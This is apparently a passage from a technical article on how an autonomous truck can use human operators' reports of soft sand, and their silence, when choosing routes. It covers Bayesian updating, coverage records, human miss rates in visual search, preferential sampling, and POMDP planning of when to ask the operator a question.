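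One option in the patent is to require more confidence before accepting a report of a more severe obstruction. This is reasonable if the main worry is that a false report will divert a whole fleet from a busy street. For sand, a more severe hazard should require less confidence, because the greater the loss from bogging down, the lower the probability at which the truck should turn away. It is better to store a doubtful report with its level of confidence than to reject it. Fairfield and colleagues would also send a second vehicle to investigate when confidence is low, but a truck without a sand sensor can investigate the hollow only by driving into it.

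### Position error and old photographs

An aerial photograph may sit several metres out of line with the vehicle's map, a fault called *misregistration*. The ground may also have changed since the aircraft flew over. Both faults make a report less informative, so they should move the probability back towards the prior. A simple rule is

$$p = 0.10 + w\,(r - 0.10),$$

where $r$ is the probability of sand that the report would justify if it were perfectly placed and made from a photograph taken today. The weight $w$ runs from 1 for such a report down to 0 for a worthless one.

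For position error, $w$ is the chance that the truck will drive on the ground the operator examined. Suppose she examines a strip 20 m wide, centred on the track's position in the photograph, and reports it firm with $r = 0.01$. If the sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 m, the real track lies inside her strip with probability 0.68. The probability of sand is then $0.10 - 0.68 \times 0.09 = 0.039$, and the truck can still take the shortcut. With a standard deviation of 20 m, $w$ falls to 0.38 and the probability of sand rises to 0.066, so the truck should detour.

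The operator can fix this by examining more ground. A firm strip 60 m wide contains the real track with probability 0.87 even at the larger error, which lowers the probability of sand to 0.022. She could also mark a gate that appears in both the photograph and the vehicle's map, so the software can measure the offset and correct it.

Position error affects reports of sand much less. If $r$ is 0.80 and $w$ is 0.38, the probability is still 0.37, far above the threshold of 0.05. A designer who wants a rule without probabilities can enlarge the areas marked soft and shrink the areas marked firm by the likely position error.

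Age works in a similar way. Suppose that wind or water remakes each stretch of ground at random moments, and that a remade stretch is soft with the prior probability of 0.10. The weight then halves over a fixed period, the half-life $h$, so after $t$ days

$$w = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If a report of firm ground has a half-life of 60 days and no position error, the probability of sand rises back to 0.05 after 51 days. If the report also has a 10 m position error, the weights for age and position multiply, and the probability returns to 0.05 after only 18 days.

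The software must count a report's age from the day the photograph was taken. If the photograph is already 45 days old when the operator examines it, her report supports using the shortcut for 6 more days. If the software counted from when she pressed "send", it would keep using the shortcut until the photograph was 96 days old, when the probability of sand would be 0.07.

When a report expires, the software should reset the hazard estimate for that location to its prior, not to zero. If it deletes an old polygon and treats the unmarked area as firm ground, the truck will drive across a hollow that someone once marked as soft. A half-life is also a poor model of how reports about a ford go out of date, since one flood can change the ford's depth overnight. For fords and washouts, it would make more sense to expire every report after heavy rain.

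### Keeping track of where the operator has looked

*Silence* is the absence of a hazard report about a place, whatever the reason. The operator may have examined the place and found nothing, or she may have taken a break before she got to it. In the sand example, the route can depend on which of these happened. A *coverage record* logs which places she has examined, so that software can tell the two cases apart.

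The simplest way to collect an explicit statement for every place is to divide the map into square tiles and have the operator mark each tile as examined. But after the first fifty empty tiles, people tend to click without looking. Smaller tiles don't necessarily improve the search. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe split a search display into halves and showed people one half before the other, and they still missed many rare targets.

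The scale of an aerial image affects how reliably people spot objects in it. Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, estimated that people found more than 90% of objects that covered at least about 100 by 100 pixels, and less than 80% of those below about 66 by 66. At 15 cm per pixel, a patch of sand 10 m across is about 67 pixels wide. A tile viewer could enlarge the patch but would not add detail.

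A *viewing log* takes no effort from the operator, because the software records which parts of the image were on her screen, at what zoom and for how long. But she may not have looked at everything on the screen. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) separates *search errors*, in which a person never looks directly at the target, from *recognition errors*, in which she looks at it and misjudges it. An automatic detector reduced false alarms in that study but made no significant difference to search errors. Viewing logs also don't show how the operator's attention varied across the screen. Rhodes and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to spot objects near the centre of an image.

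An eye tracker would detect many of the search errors, but it is extra equipment. It would also still count a patch of sand as examined if the operator looked at it and mistook it for clay.

The best simple option is probably a button that marks a tile as examined, and that works only after the tile has been on screen at a suitable zoom for a few seconds. The record should store the image, its date and the operator's name with each tile, because "examined" means that the operator looked at the image and doesn't guarantee that the ground is clear.

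### How much people miss

The *hit rate* is the chance that an operator reports a hazard when she examines a place that has one. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that she reports a hazard when she examines a place that has none. Experiments in which people looked for man-made objects from above give a rough idea of what rates to expect.

Rhodes and colleagues showed satellite images to online workers and asked them to mark every object of the same type as a sample, such as a helicopter or a storage tank. In the first experiment, with 417 people in the analysis, the workers found 68% of the objects, and 34% of their marks were wrong. In the second, with 249 people, they found 72%, and 27% of their marks were wrong.

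The share of an operator's reports that are wrong differs from her false-alarm rate, which is the share of the firm tiles she examined that she reported as soft. A designer who confuses the two will get the posterior badly wrong. If an operator examines 1,000 tiles, finds 70 of the 100 soft ones, and is wrong in 34% of her reports, she has made about 36 false reports on 900 firm tiles, a false-alarm rate of 4%. If 500 tiles were soft and she found 350, the same 34% would mean about 180 false reports on 500 firm tiles, a rate of 36%. The designer therefore needs to know how many firm tiles she examined, which is another use for the coverage record. Rhodes and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because their images had no countable set of empty places.

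Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues had 24 geoinformatics students look for small solar panels in an aerial photograph of the Negev desert. In every condition, the students missed panels more often than they marked something else by mistake. The six with professional experience, 22 months on average, did not do significantly better than the rest. Taking the majority vote of three people working independently reduced false detections but did not significantly change the share of panels found. For sand, a majority vote therefore reduces the less serious error. Taking the detour around firm ground wastes 5, while driving into sand is 95 worse than taking the detour, so it would be a mistake to discard a report because two colleagues disagree with it.

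Rhodes and colleagues used solar panels as targets, which have sharp edges, and put at least one in every image. An operator looking for sand has to judge a vague patch of colour, and nine times in ten there is no sand.

Rarity itself makes people miss things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, and found that they missed far more tools when tools were rare. Many later experiments replicated the result. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer. The frequency of sand in the example is 10%.

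People miss very rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

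Even trained professionals miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this effect in airport screeners. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists in a working clinic. According to the trade-press summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to nine months of ordinary screening. The clinic's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

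*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates a searcher's *sensitivity*, her ability to tell targets from everything else, from her *criterion*, the amount of evidence she wants before she reports a target. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while sensitivity did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, which suggests that the average is somewhat inflated. More than half of the eligible comparisons were also left out because they lacked data.

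This is fairly good news for a designer, because an operator's criterion for reporting is easier to change than their eyesight. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies, of which only one raised detection. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. It also raised false alarms, which is a serious drawback in a cancer clinic, but when the hazard is sand the user should accept quite a few false alarms to avoid one miss. Operators should report suspicions and mark them as such in the confidence field.

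Feedback on every tile is riskier. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in experiments that gave feedback after every search, probably because people kept seeing how rarely there was anything to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a method that mixes in searches with known targets and gives feedback only on those. People missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the types that the researchers had planted. An operator's software could likewise add old photographs of known soft spots to her queue, provided it keeps them off the truck's map.

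Inattention also contributes to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people at target rates of 10% and 50% and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Short sessions or a second look might help. But Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, point out that some misses happen by chance, while others are caused by the target or the scene and are likely to recur when the same person sees the same display again. A second look would therefore probably work better with a photograph from another season.

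The truck should not use any of these percentages directly. Planted photographs can give a local hit rate, but only if there are many of them. If an operator finds 14 of 20 soft spots, her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.86. Making half the test tiles soft would collect the data faster, but it would also make her measured hit rate higher than her rate in ordinary work, and the truck would then give too much weight to her silence as evidence that the ground is firm.

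### Reports in ordinary language

A farmer on the phone won't draw polygons, but a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can turn his speech or typed text into the fields of a report. Suppose he says, "The pale bit just past the second gate looks soft, but it's fine after the wash." The software has to determine which gate is second from the direction he is travelling, and how far "just past" reaches. It should record soft sand with moderate confidence, and put the firm ground he mentions at the end in the coverage record. It also has to establish whether he is looking at the ground or at last year's photograph, because that determines the date of the observation.

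The main danger is that the model fills in missing details with plausible guesses. If nobody gave a date, it should leave the date blank and ask for it. Words can also be as ambiguous as the red polygon. "Stay out of that hollow" is a command, probably based on a fact about the place, and the software should ask what is wrong with the hollow before it records the hazard as sand.

The software should then draw the place on a map and have the speaker confirm it. Someone without a screen can confirm a description read back over the phone, such as "the first 50 metres north of the Miller gate". The software should also keep the speaker's original words so a person can check them if the truck later gets stuck.

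The software can make errors when it turns the operator's reports into map entries, and these add to her own. If she notices 70% of soft spots and the software puts 95% of her reports in the right place, the map will correctly show about 67% of them. Each misplaced report creates a false alarm and leaves the real hazard unmarked. A designer should therefore measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from the finished map entries, not from what the operator said.

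Speech is a poor way to collect coverage, the record of which areas the operator has checked, because people mention the soft patch and leave out the ordinary stretches they looked at on the way to it. An operator who dictates reports while looking at imagery still needs a viewing log or a tile button to record what she has viewed. When a farmer reports by phone, the software can ask which stretches he has driven since the last rain.

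## Combining reports and silence with the prior

The truck uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of sand on each stretch of its route. The calculation combines the prior with the operator's hazard reports, the map tiles she marked as examined, and the tiles she never opened, taking into account her hit rate and false-alarm rate.

The sand example needs three more invented numbers. The operator examines 60% of stretches, and for now we assume her choice doesn't depend on where the sand is. Her hit rate is 0.8, slightly better than people achieved in Rhodes and colleagues' aerial searches, and her false-alarm rate is 0.05.

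### Bayes' rule for a report and for silence

Let $p$ be the prior, $c$ the coverage (the share of stretches she examines), $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The operator reports a soft stretch if she examines it and notices the sand, which has probability $ch = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. She reports a firm stretch by mistake with probability $cf = 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. Bayes' rule divides the probability of sand together with a report by the probability of any report at all:

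$$P(\text{sand} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{p\,ch}{p\,ch + (1-p)\,cf} = \frac{0.048}{0.048 + 0.027} = 0.64.$$

Coverage is a factor in every term, so it cancels. A report is equally strong evidence whether the operator examined the whole map or a tenth of it.

Coverage does matter for silence. A soft stretch gets no report if she skipped it or if she examined it and missed the sand, which together have probability $1 - ch = 0.52$. For a firm stretch the figure is $1 - cf = 0.97$. If the truck doesn't know which stretches she examined,

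$$P(\text{sand} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-ch)}{p\,(1-ch) + (1-p)(1-cf)} = \frac{0.052}{0.052 + 0.873} = 0.056.$$

A coverage record splits silence into two cases. If she examined the stretch and reported nothing,

$$P(\text{sand} \mid \text{examined and clear}) = \frac{p\,(1-h)}{p\,(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.855} = 0.023.$$

If she didn't examine it, the truck has learned nothing and the probability stays at 0.10. Counting a thousand stretches gives the same results:

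| What the truck knows | Soft | Firm | Total | Probability of sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 48 | 27 | 75 | 0.64 |
| Examined and clear | 12 | 513 | 525 | 0.023 |
| Not examined | 40 | 360 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Silence, coverage unknown | 52 | 873 | 925 | 0.056 |

The calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of the chance of sand to the chance of firm ground:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{sand})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{firm})}.$$

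The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A report multiplies them by 16, "examined and clear" multiplies them by about 0.21, and silence with unknown coverage multiplies them by about 0.54.

An operator's stated confidence should also be stored as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that when she is "fairly sure" the ground is soft, the probability that it is soft is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. If the prior odds were 1 to 9, her report multiplied them by 27. The designer should store the 27 rather than the 0.75, because in a district where only 2% of the ground is soft, the same report gives a probability of about 0.36.

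The rule for position error and old photographs then applies to these posteriors. A stretch that she examined and found clear has a 0.023 probability of containing a hazard. A 10 m position error raises that to 0.048, so the truck should only just prefer the shortcut. With no position error and a half-life of 60 days, her report justifies taking the shortcut for about 37 days.

### What the coverage record is worth

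The truck should take the shortcut only when the probability of sand is below 0.05. Four systems that differ only in how they use the operator's work give these results:

| System | After a report | After silence | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | – | Detour | 5.00 |
| Reports, silence read as "safe" | Detour | Shortcut | 5.575 |
| Reports, silence read correctly, no coverage record | Detour | Detour | 5.00 |
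| Reports with a coverage record | Detour | Shortcut if examined, otherwise detour | 3.575 |

Over a thousand decisions, the system that treats silence as safe detours 75 times, which costs 375. It takes the shortcut the other 925 times and bogs down on 52 of them, which costs 5,200, for a total of 5,575. With a coverage record, the total falls to 3,575: 375 for detours after reports, 1,200 for bogging down on the 12 soft stretches the operator missed, and 2,000 for detours around the 400 stretches she didn't examine.

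So a truck that treats silence as a sign of safety does worse than one that receives no reports and relies on the prior. It avoids 48 patches of sand, but it also drives over 400 stretches that nobody checked, 40 of which are soft. A designer could easily overlook this problem if the truck previously ignored sand, because the reports would appear to have nearly halved its expected cost from 10, when the prior alone would have reduced it to 5.

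Interpreting silence correctly avoids the loss but produces no gain, because the probability of sand, at 0.056, is still slightly above the threshold and the truck detours whether or not it receives a report. With these numbers, the whole gain of 1.425 per decision depends on the coverage record.

This result depends on coverage. Once the operator examines more than about 68% of stretches, silence alone lowers the probability below 0.05, and a truck that treats silence as safe happens to choose the right route. The record is still valuable above that level. At 70% coverage, it reduces the expected cost from 4.84 to 3.34.

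The gain also disappears if her hit rate is below 0.55, because then even a report of "examined and clear" leaves the probability above 0.05. A test with only 20 planted soft spots may not rule out a hit rate that low, so a cautious designer would plant more before letting the truck rely on her.

The formulas also let us calculate the benefit of advising operators to report mere suspicions. If this raises an operator's hit rate to 0.9 but triples her false-alarm rate to 0.15, the expected cost with a coverage record falls from 3.575 to 3.275.

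Research on *social sensing*, which collects observations from many people and their phones, supports the distinction between the two kinds of silence. In *Exploitation of Physical Constraints for Reliable Social Sensing*, Wang, Abdelzaher and colleagues mapped stop signs from about 300 hours of driving by 34 people. A phone reported a stop sign whenever its car waited 2 to 10 seconds. Their improved method counted a car's silence against a sign only if the car's satellite-positioning record placed it there, so that record served as a kind of coverage record. This method found 139 of the 190 signs, while the version that counted every car's silence found 127 and made one more false identification.

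The difference was much larger in Ouyang, Srivastava and colleagues' *Truth Discovery in Crowdsourced Detection of Spatial Events*, which used taxi records to find traffic lights. In one half of a San Francisco test area, a majority vote that counted every missing report as a "no" found about 10% of the real lights. Methods that estimated each taxi's hit and false-alarm rates, but still counted missing reports as "no", found 42% to 43%. Models that also estimated the chance that each taxi had visited each place found about 90%. In Rome, where the taxis covered more of the test places, even the majority vote found 60% of the lights in one area and 77% in the other.

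In both studies, software generated the claims from the cars' movements, so we can learn little from the results about how people choose what to report. The taxi study could do well without recording visits because it also had a hundred sources. The taxi study's formula for a missing report reduces to the silence formula above if nobody reports a place they haven't visited. After one operator's silence, the probability of sand is 0.056. If a second operator with the same rates chose her stretches independently and was also silent, the probability would fall to 0.031.

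### Where the prior comes from

Given the operator's hit and false-alarm rates, her input can change the route only if the prior probability of sand is between about 0.003 and 0.20. If the prior is higher, "examined and clear" does not bring the probability below 0.05, and if it is lower, even a report of sand should not turn the truck away from the shortcut.

A terrain map is a natural starting point for the prior. Suppose the map divides the thousand stretches into 200 on pale ground, of which 40% are soft, and 800 on dark ground, of which 2.5% are soft. Overall, 10% of the stretches are still soft, but the truck can now detour around the pale ground and cross the dark. Its expected cost falls from 5 to 3 before anyone sends a report.

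With more map features, the designer needs a regression. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate where a plant grows, and Gelfand and Shirota (2018), in *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data and for fusion of presence/absence data*, set out the usual model:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k + \rho.$$

Here the $x$'s are map features, the $\beta$'s are weights that the designer fits to past observations, and $\rho$ adjusts for the neighbourhood. The adjustment is needed because a place next to known sand is more likely to be sandy than its map features alone suggest. In the example, where $x_1$ is 1 for pale ground and 0 for dark, $\beta_0$ is about −3.66 and $\beta_1$ is about 3.26. Gelfand and Shirota fitted such models to invasive plants at more than 4,000 sites in New England, using climate measurements as features. Ground that will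 bog down a truck may be harder to predict from a map.

They also explain why a list of finds is a poor substitute for a survey. Museum records of a plant show where people found it, and can at most indicate where finds are relatively common. They don't give the probability that the plant grows in a given place, because nobody recorded the places without it. A log of winch call-outs has the same problem. Thirty call-outs on one track and ten on another may only mean that the first track carries more traffic, so the log should also include trips that didn't need a winch.

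Even complete trip records give too low a rate of soft ground if drivers avoided stretches that looked soft. Suppose they crossed 200 stretches and bogged down on 8. The apparent rate is 4%, and a truck that used it as the prior would always take the shortcut. If 10% of all stretches are soft, the truck's expected cost is 10.

Statisticians call this *preferential sampling*, where the choice of places to measure depends on the quantity being measured. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) gives the example of pollution, which people tend to measure near its sources, so the average reading is too high for the region as a whole.

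Some of the designer's estimates may be correct despite the bias. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, studied ordinary least-squares regression when the choice of places to sample depends on the measured quantity. In large samples, the intercept $\beta_0$ was off by the covariance between that quantity and the logarithm of the sampling rate at the same place, but the other weights were correct. By analogy, biased trip records might correctly show how much riskier pale ground is than dark ground, while understating the risk on both.

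The proof covers continuous measurements that follow a bell curve, but bogging down is a yes-or-no event. A designer who wants to rely on the result could log how many centimetres the wheels sank on each crossing, which is closer to what the proof assumes. Sending a truck across a few randomly chosen stretches would check the overall level more directly.

When there are few records, the designer can add an expert's estimate by counting it as a number of imaginary trips. Suppose a local driver says that one stretch in ten is soft, and the designer gives her estimate the weight of twenty trips. It then counts as 2 soft stretches and 18 firm ones. Combined with thirty real trips on representative ground, 6 of them onto soft stretches, this gives a prior of $(2+6)/(20+30) = 0.16$. But if she based her estimate for a particular hollow on this year's photograph, the designer must not also count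 a hazard report based on the same photograph as new evidence.

### Combining several reports

If two reports are independent given the state of the ground, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two such reports of sand give odds of $16 \times 16 / 9$, or a probability of 0.97. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) makes the same independence assumption when combining a drone's camera readings with a person's statements about a moving target.

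Operators can also disagree. One report of sand and two independent findings of "examined and clear" leave the probability at 0.073, so the truck should still detour even though most operators found no sand. A third clear finding would lower it to 0.016.

Two operators who look at the same image do not make independent errors. If wind has left a firm-looking crust over the sand, both will probably miss it, and if a cloud's shadow looks like a soft patch, both may report it. Suppose that 15% of soft stretches look firm in the photograph to everybody, and that each operator independently misses about 6% of the rest. Each operator's hit rate is still 0.8, but both miss 15.3% of soft stretches, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

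The difference affects the route where sand is common. With a prior of 0.30, one "examined and clear" report lowers the probability to 0.083. If the truck treats a second such report as independent, it calculates 0.019 and crosses. The correct figure, allowing for the shared 15% and keeping the false alarms independent, is 0.068. Crossing then has an expected cost of 6.8, so the truck should detour.

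For reports of sand, dependence matters less while the detour's cost is low, because the probability of sand is far above the threshold whether the second report is independent (0.97) or repeats the first (0.64). If a flood raised the detour's cost to 70, the threshold would be 0.70, and the second report would justify the detour only if it were independent.

*The Age of Social Sensing* (2018) points out that people often pass on what others told them as if they had seen it themselves, so one mistake can spread through many sources. Three farmers who phone about the same hollow may all be relying on what one of them saw while driving past. The software should ask each caller whether they saw the ground themselves, and record where every report came from.

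A designer can measure the dependence by showing two operators the same planted photographs and counting how often both miss the same spot. The truck would then use this joint rate instead of multiplying the individual rates. If many people label each image, software can also estimate how difficult each image is. GLAD, one of the methods Ouyang and colleagues compared with their own, does this. A simpler rule is to count everything from one photograph as a single finding.

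### When skipping a place is evidence

So far we have assumed that the operator chooses which stretches to examine without regard to the sand. Real operators are more likely to look where the ground seems dangerous. A stretch the operator skips is then safer than average, because something about it made her think it wasn't worth checking.

Let $e_1$ be the chance that she examines a soft stretch and $e_0$ the chance that she examines a firm one. Then

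$$P(\text{sand} \mid \text{not examined}) = \frac{p\,(1-e_1)}{p\,(1-e_1) + (1-p)(1-e_0)}.$$

When $e_1 = e_0$, the formula gives back the prior.

If the operator in the pale and dark ground example examines all 200 pale stretches and a random half of the 800 dark ones, her coverage is still 60%. She examines 90 of the 100 soft stretches and 510 of the 900 firm ones, so $e_1 = 0.90$ and $e_0 = 0.567$. The 400 stretches she skips are all dark, and 10 of them are soft, so the probability that a skipped stretch is soft is 0.025.

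A truck that can't tell pale ground from dark and assigns a probability of 0.10 to every stretch she skipped will detour around those 400 stretches, at an expected cost of 4.29. If it assigns 0.025 instead, it crosses them and the expected cost falls to 3.29. The coverage record then no longer affects the route, because skipped stretches and those examined and found clear (now at 0.036) are both below the threshold. The earlier result, in which the record accounted for the whole gain, therefore holds only if she chooses which stretches to examine independently of where the sand is.

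The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If blowing dust hides the sandiest ground in the photograph, she may be able to examine only 42% of the soft stretches but 62% of the firm ones. A skipped stretch then has a 0.145 chance of sand. At the usual costs, the truck would detour whether it used 0.10 or 0.145. But if the detour cost 12, the threshold for detouring would be 0.12, and a truck that assumed a 0.10 chance would wrongly drive through the stretch.

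Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. Here the missing data are the operator's findings on the stretches she skipped. According to *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, data are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same chance of being missing. An operator meets this condition if she examines tiles chosen at random.

Data are *missing at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends only on what has been observed. If the truck's map shows which ground is pale, the operator's preference for pale ground does no harm, because within each colour her choice is unrelated to the sand. The truck uses 0.025 for dark ground whether or not she skipped it. Data are *missing not at random* when that chance still depends on the missing value after accounting for everything observed, as it does when the truck's map doesn't show colour.

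Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, proved that a Bayesian analysis can ignore why data are missing if they are missing at random and the parameters that govern which data are missing are distinct from those being estimated. For the truck, the second condition means roughly that learning how the operator picks her tiles reveals nothing about how common sand is. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that researchers had used the phrase inconsistently.

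The designer should find out what the operator looks at when she picks a tile and put that feature on the truck's map. In the example, adding colour lowers the expected cost to 2.34. It also shows that she is wasting the third of her effort that goes to pale ground. The prior probability of sand there is 0.40, and the probability is still 0.12 after she examines a stretch and finds it clear, so the truck detours whatever she reports. She would help more by checking the dark ground that she now skips.

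Some of her reasons for skipping a tile will never appear on a map, so the software can add to her queue a few tiles chosen at random from those she would have skipped. Her findings there, corrected for her hit and false-alarm rates, would give an estimate of how much sand the skipped ground contains.

### Earlier models of people as sensors

Roboticists have treated human statements as uncertain sensor readings for at least two decades. In *Adaptive human sensor model in sensor networks*, Kaupp, Makarenko and colleagues (2005) built a probabilistic model of human perception for a network of people and robots. They calibrated it on several people, then adapted it to each operator during use. The same order makes sense for hazard reports, because the truck can use a group average until a new operator has a record.

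In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (2008), Kaupp used such models to combine observations from a ground vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and two operators in a natural environment. In a separate navigation task, the robot asked a person for help only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighed the drawbacks of asking. Kaupp reports that this system beat ordinary remote control on performance, workload and usability.

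Nisar Ahmed and his colleagues have concentrated on what people say about places. In their approach, a phrase such as "near the gate" has a probability for every position the speaker might be describing. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) calculates it with a softmax function:

$$P(D = i \mid s) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot s + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot s + b_j}}.$$

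Here $D$ is the phrase chosen from a fixed list, $s$ is the true position, and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from calibration sessions in which people describe known positions. For example, the weights might imply that people call sand "near the gate" 88% of the time when it is 30 m away, 50% of the time at 50 m and 12% at 70 m. If the sand is equally likely to be at 30 m or 70 m before the report, "near" raises the probability of 30 m to 88%, and "not near" raises the probability of 70 m to 88%.

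This would help with a report like a farmer's "just past the second gate", which is less precise than a polygon with sharp edges. *HARPS* adds sketches to the language. The operator draws a region on the map and labels it "pond", and the drone can then understand statements about the pond and ask questions about it. In a human-subject study using a simulated search, help from a person roughly doubled the rate at which the drone caught its target. Burks and colleagues also mention, but did not implement, the idea that a label such as "sand trap" could change how the robot expects to move.

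Other work deals with unreliable statements. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (2021) assumes that people can be wrong and checks what they say against the robot's existing beliefs. Seo and Kia (2023), in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization*, let people draw a loop around a target and adjust the weight of each sketch as the system learns how reliable they are. This kind of learning is slow for hazards, because a truck that detours after a report collects no evidence of whether the sand was there.

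A designer who borrows from these models must also drop the assumption that there is only one target. In a search for one target, evidence that it is in one place makes every other place less likely. But finding sand in one hollow doesn't make sand in the next less likely, and may well make it more likely, so each stretch needs its own probability of being hazardous.

*HARPS* also assumes that the person has a fixed chance of answering a question, whatever the true situation, so an unanswered question leaves the drone's beliefs unchanged. That is reasonable when the drone asks a question while the operator is busy with another task, but it is wrong for an operator who examines a photograph and reports only the soft patches, because she is more likely to say nothing when the ground is firm.

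## Using the result in the reward and the planner

Once the truck has a probability of sand for a stretch of ground, its designer can use that probability in two ways. In the *penalty design*, as in the prior-based and report-based rewards above, the reward subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the truck takes the shortcut, whether or not there is sand. The penalty is the probability times the loss, which is 10 at the prior. In the *belief design*, the planner treats the condition of the ground as unknown, and the reward subtracts 100 if the truck drives onto soft sand and nothing if the ground is firm. The planner stores the probability separately, so it can work out how a future report would change it.

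The penalty design works with ordinary route-planning software, which already takes one number per road. It is correct for a single choice of route, but incorrect when the truck could learn more before it chooses or when one patch of sand affects several stretches.

### What the planner needs to represent

The usual framework for the belief design is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of repeated decisions in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) defines a POMDP by the parts in the left column below.

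| Part | In the sand example |
|---|---|
| States | Where the truck is, and whether the shortcut is soft or firm |
| Actions | Take the shortcut, take the detour, or ask the operator to examine the shortcut |
| Transition probabilities | Soft sand stops the truck, and asking leaves the ground as it was |
| Observations | "Sand" or "examined and clear" |
| Observation probabilities | Hit rate 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.05 |
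| Reward | −100 for bogging down, −5 for the detour, minus a fee for asking |
| Starting belief | 0.10 chance of sand |
| Discount on later rewards | Unnecessary for one short trip |

The *belief state* is the set of probabilities that the planner holds over the states. Here it comes down to one number, the chance of sand, which the planner updates with Bayes' rule as before. To score an action $a$ under a belief $b$, the planner averages the reward over the possible states $s$:

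$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s, a).$$

For the shortcut, this gives −10, the same as the fixed penalty. So if the truck makes only one decision and will get no more evidence, it chooses the same route under both designs, whatever the probability of sand.

Now suppose that evidence may arrive before the truck chooses. Let $P$ be the probability of sand after that evidence. Nobody can say today what $P$ will be, but its average is today's 0.10. The penalty design plans with the average, while the belief design plans to choose a route once $P$ is known. Their expected costs are

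$$\min(100\,E[P],\ 5) \quad \text{and} \quad E[\min(100P,\ 5)].$$

The cost on the right is never higher, because the truck can pick the lower-cost route for each value of $P$. The two costs are equal when every possible $P$ falls on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

A designer who switches from penalties to beliefs needs to delete the penalties. If the planner subtracts both the fixed penalty and the loss from the unknown fact, it counts the sand twice, and the truck detours whenever the probability is above 0.025.

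### When a question is worth its fee

Suppose the operator has not examined the shortcut, and the truck can ask her to do so for a fee of 1, which covers her time and the truck's wait. She will report sand with probability $0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.125$, and the truck will then detour. Otherwise it will take the shortcut. The chance that there is sand and she misses it is $0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. The expected cost of asking is

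$$1 + 0.125 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 100 = 3.625,$$

compared with 5 for detouring straight away. The belief design asks.

The penalty design takes the detour, which costs 5 rather than 10, and never asks the operator. If the designer adds a question to the list of actions, the question costs 1 without changing either figure, so the best plan that includes it appears to cost 6. The truck can still make good use of reports that the operator volunteers, because the software may recalculate the penalty whenever one comes in. But the model it plans with doesn't include the possibility that asking could lead to a better choice of route.

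Before the fee, the operator's answer is worth 5 − 2.625 = 2.375, so the truck should not ask if the fee is higher than that. A faultless answer would be worth 4.5. Burks and colleagues describe earlier planners that treat a person as an oracle who gives perfect information for a fixed fee. With this operator, such a planner would ask even when the fee was between 2.375 and 4.5, which is more than the answer is worth.

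At a fee of 1, the question is worth asking when the prior is between about 0.016 and 0.158. Below that range the truck should cross without asking, and above it the truck should detour without asking. If the fee applies even when the operator doesn't answer, she has to answer at least 42% of the time for the question to be worth asking at a prior of 0.10.

A designer can get this behaviour without a full POMDP planner. The software runs an ordinary route planner three times, using the current probability, the probability after a report of sand, and the probability after a report of "examined and clear". It then averages the last two costs, weighted by the probability of each answer, adds the fee, and compares the total with the cost of acting now.

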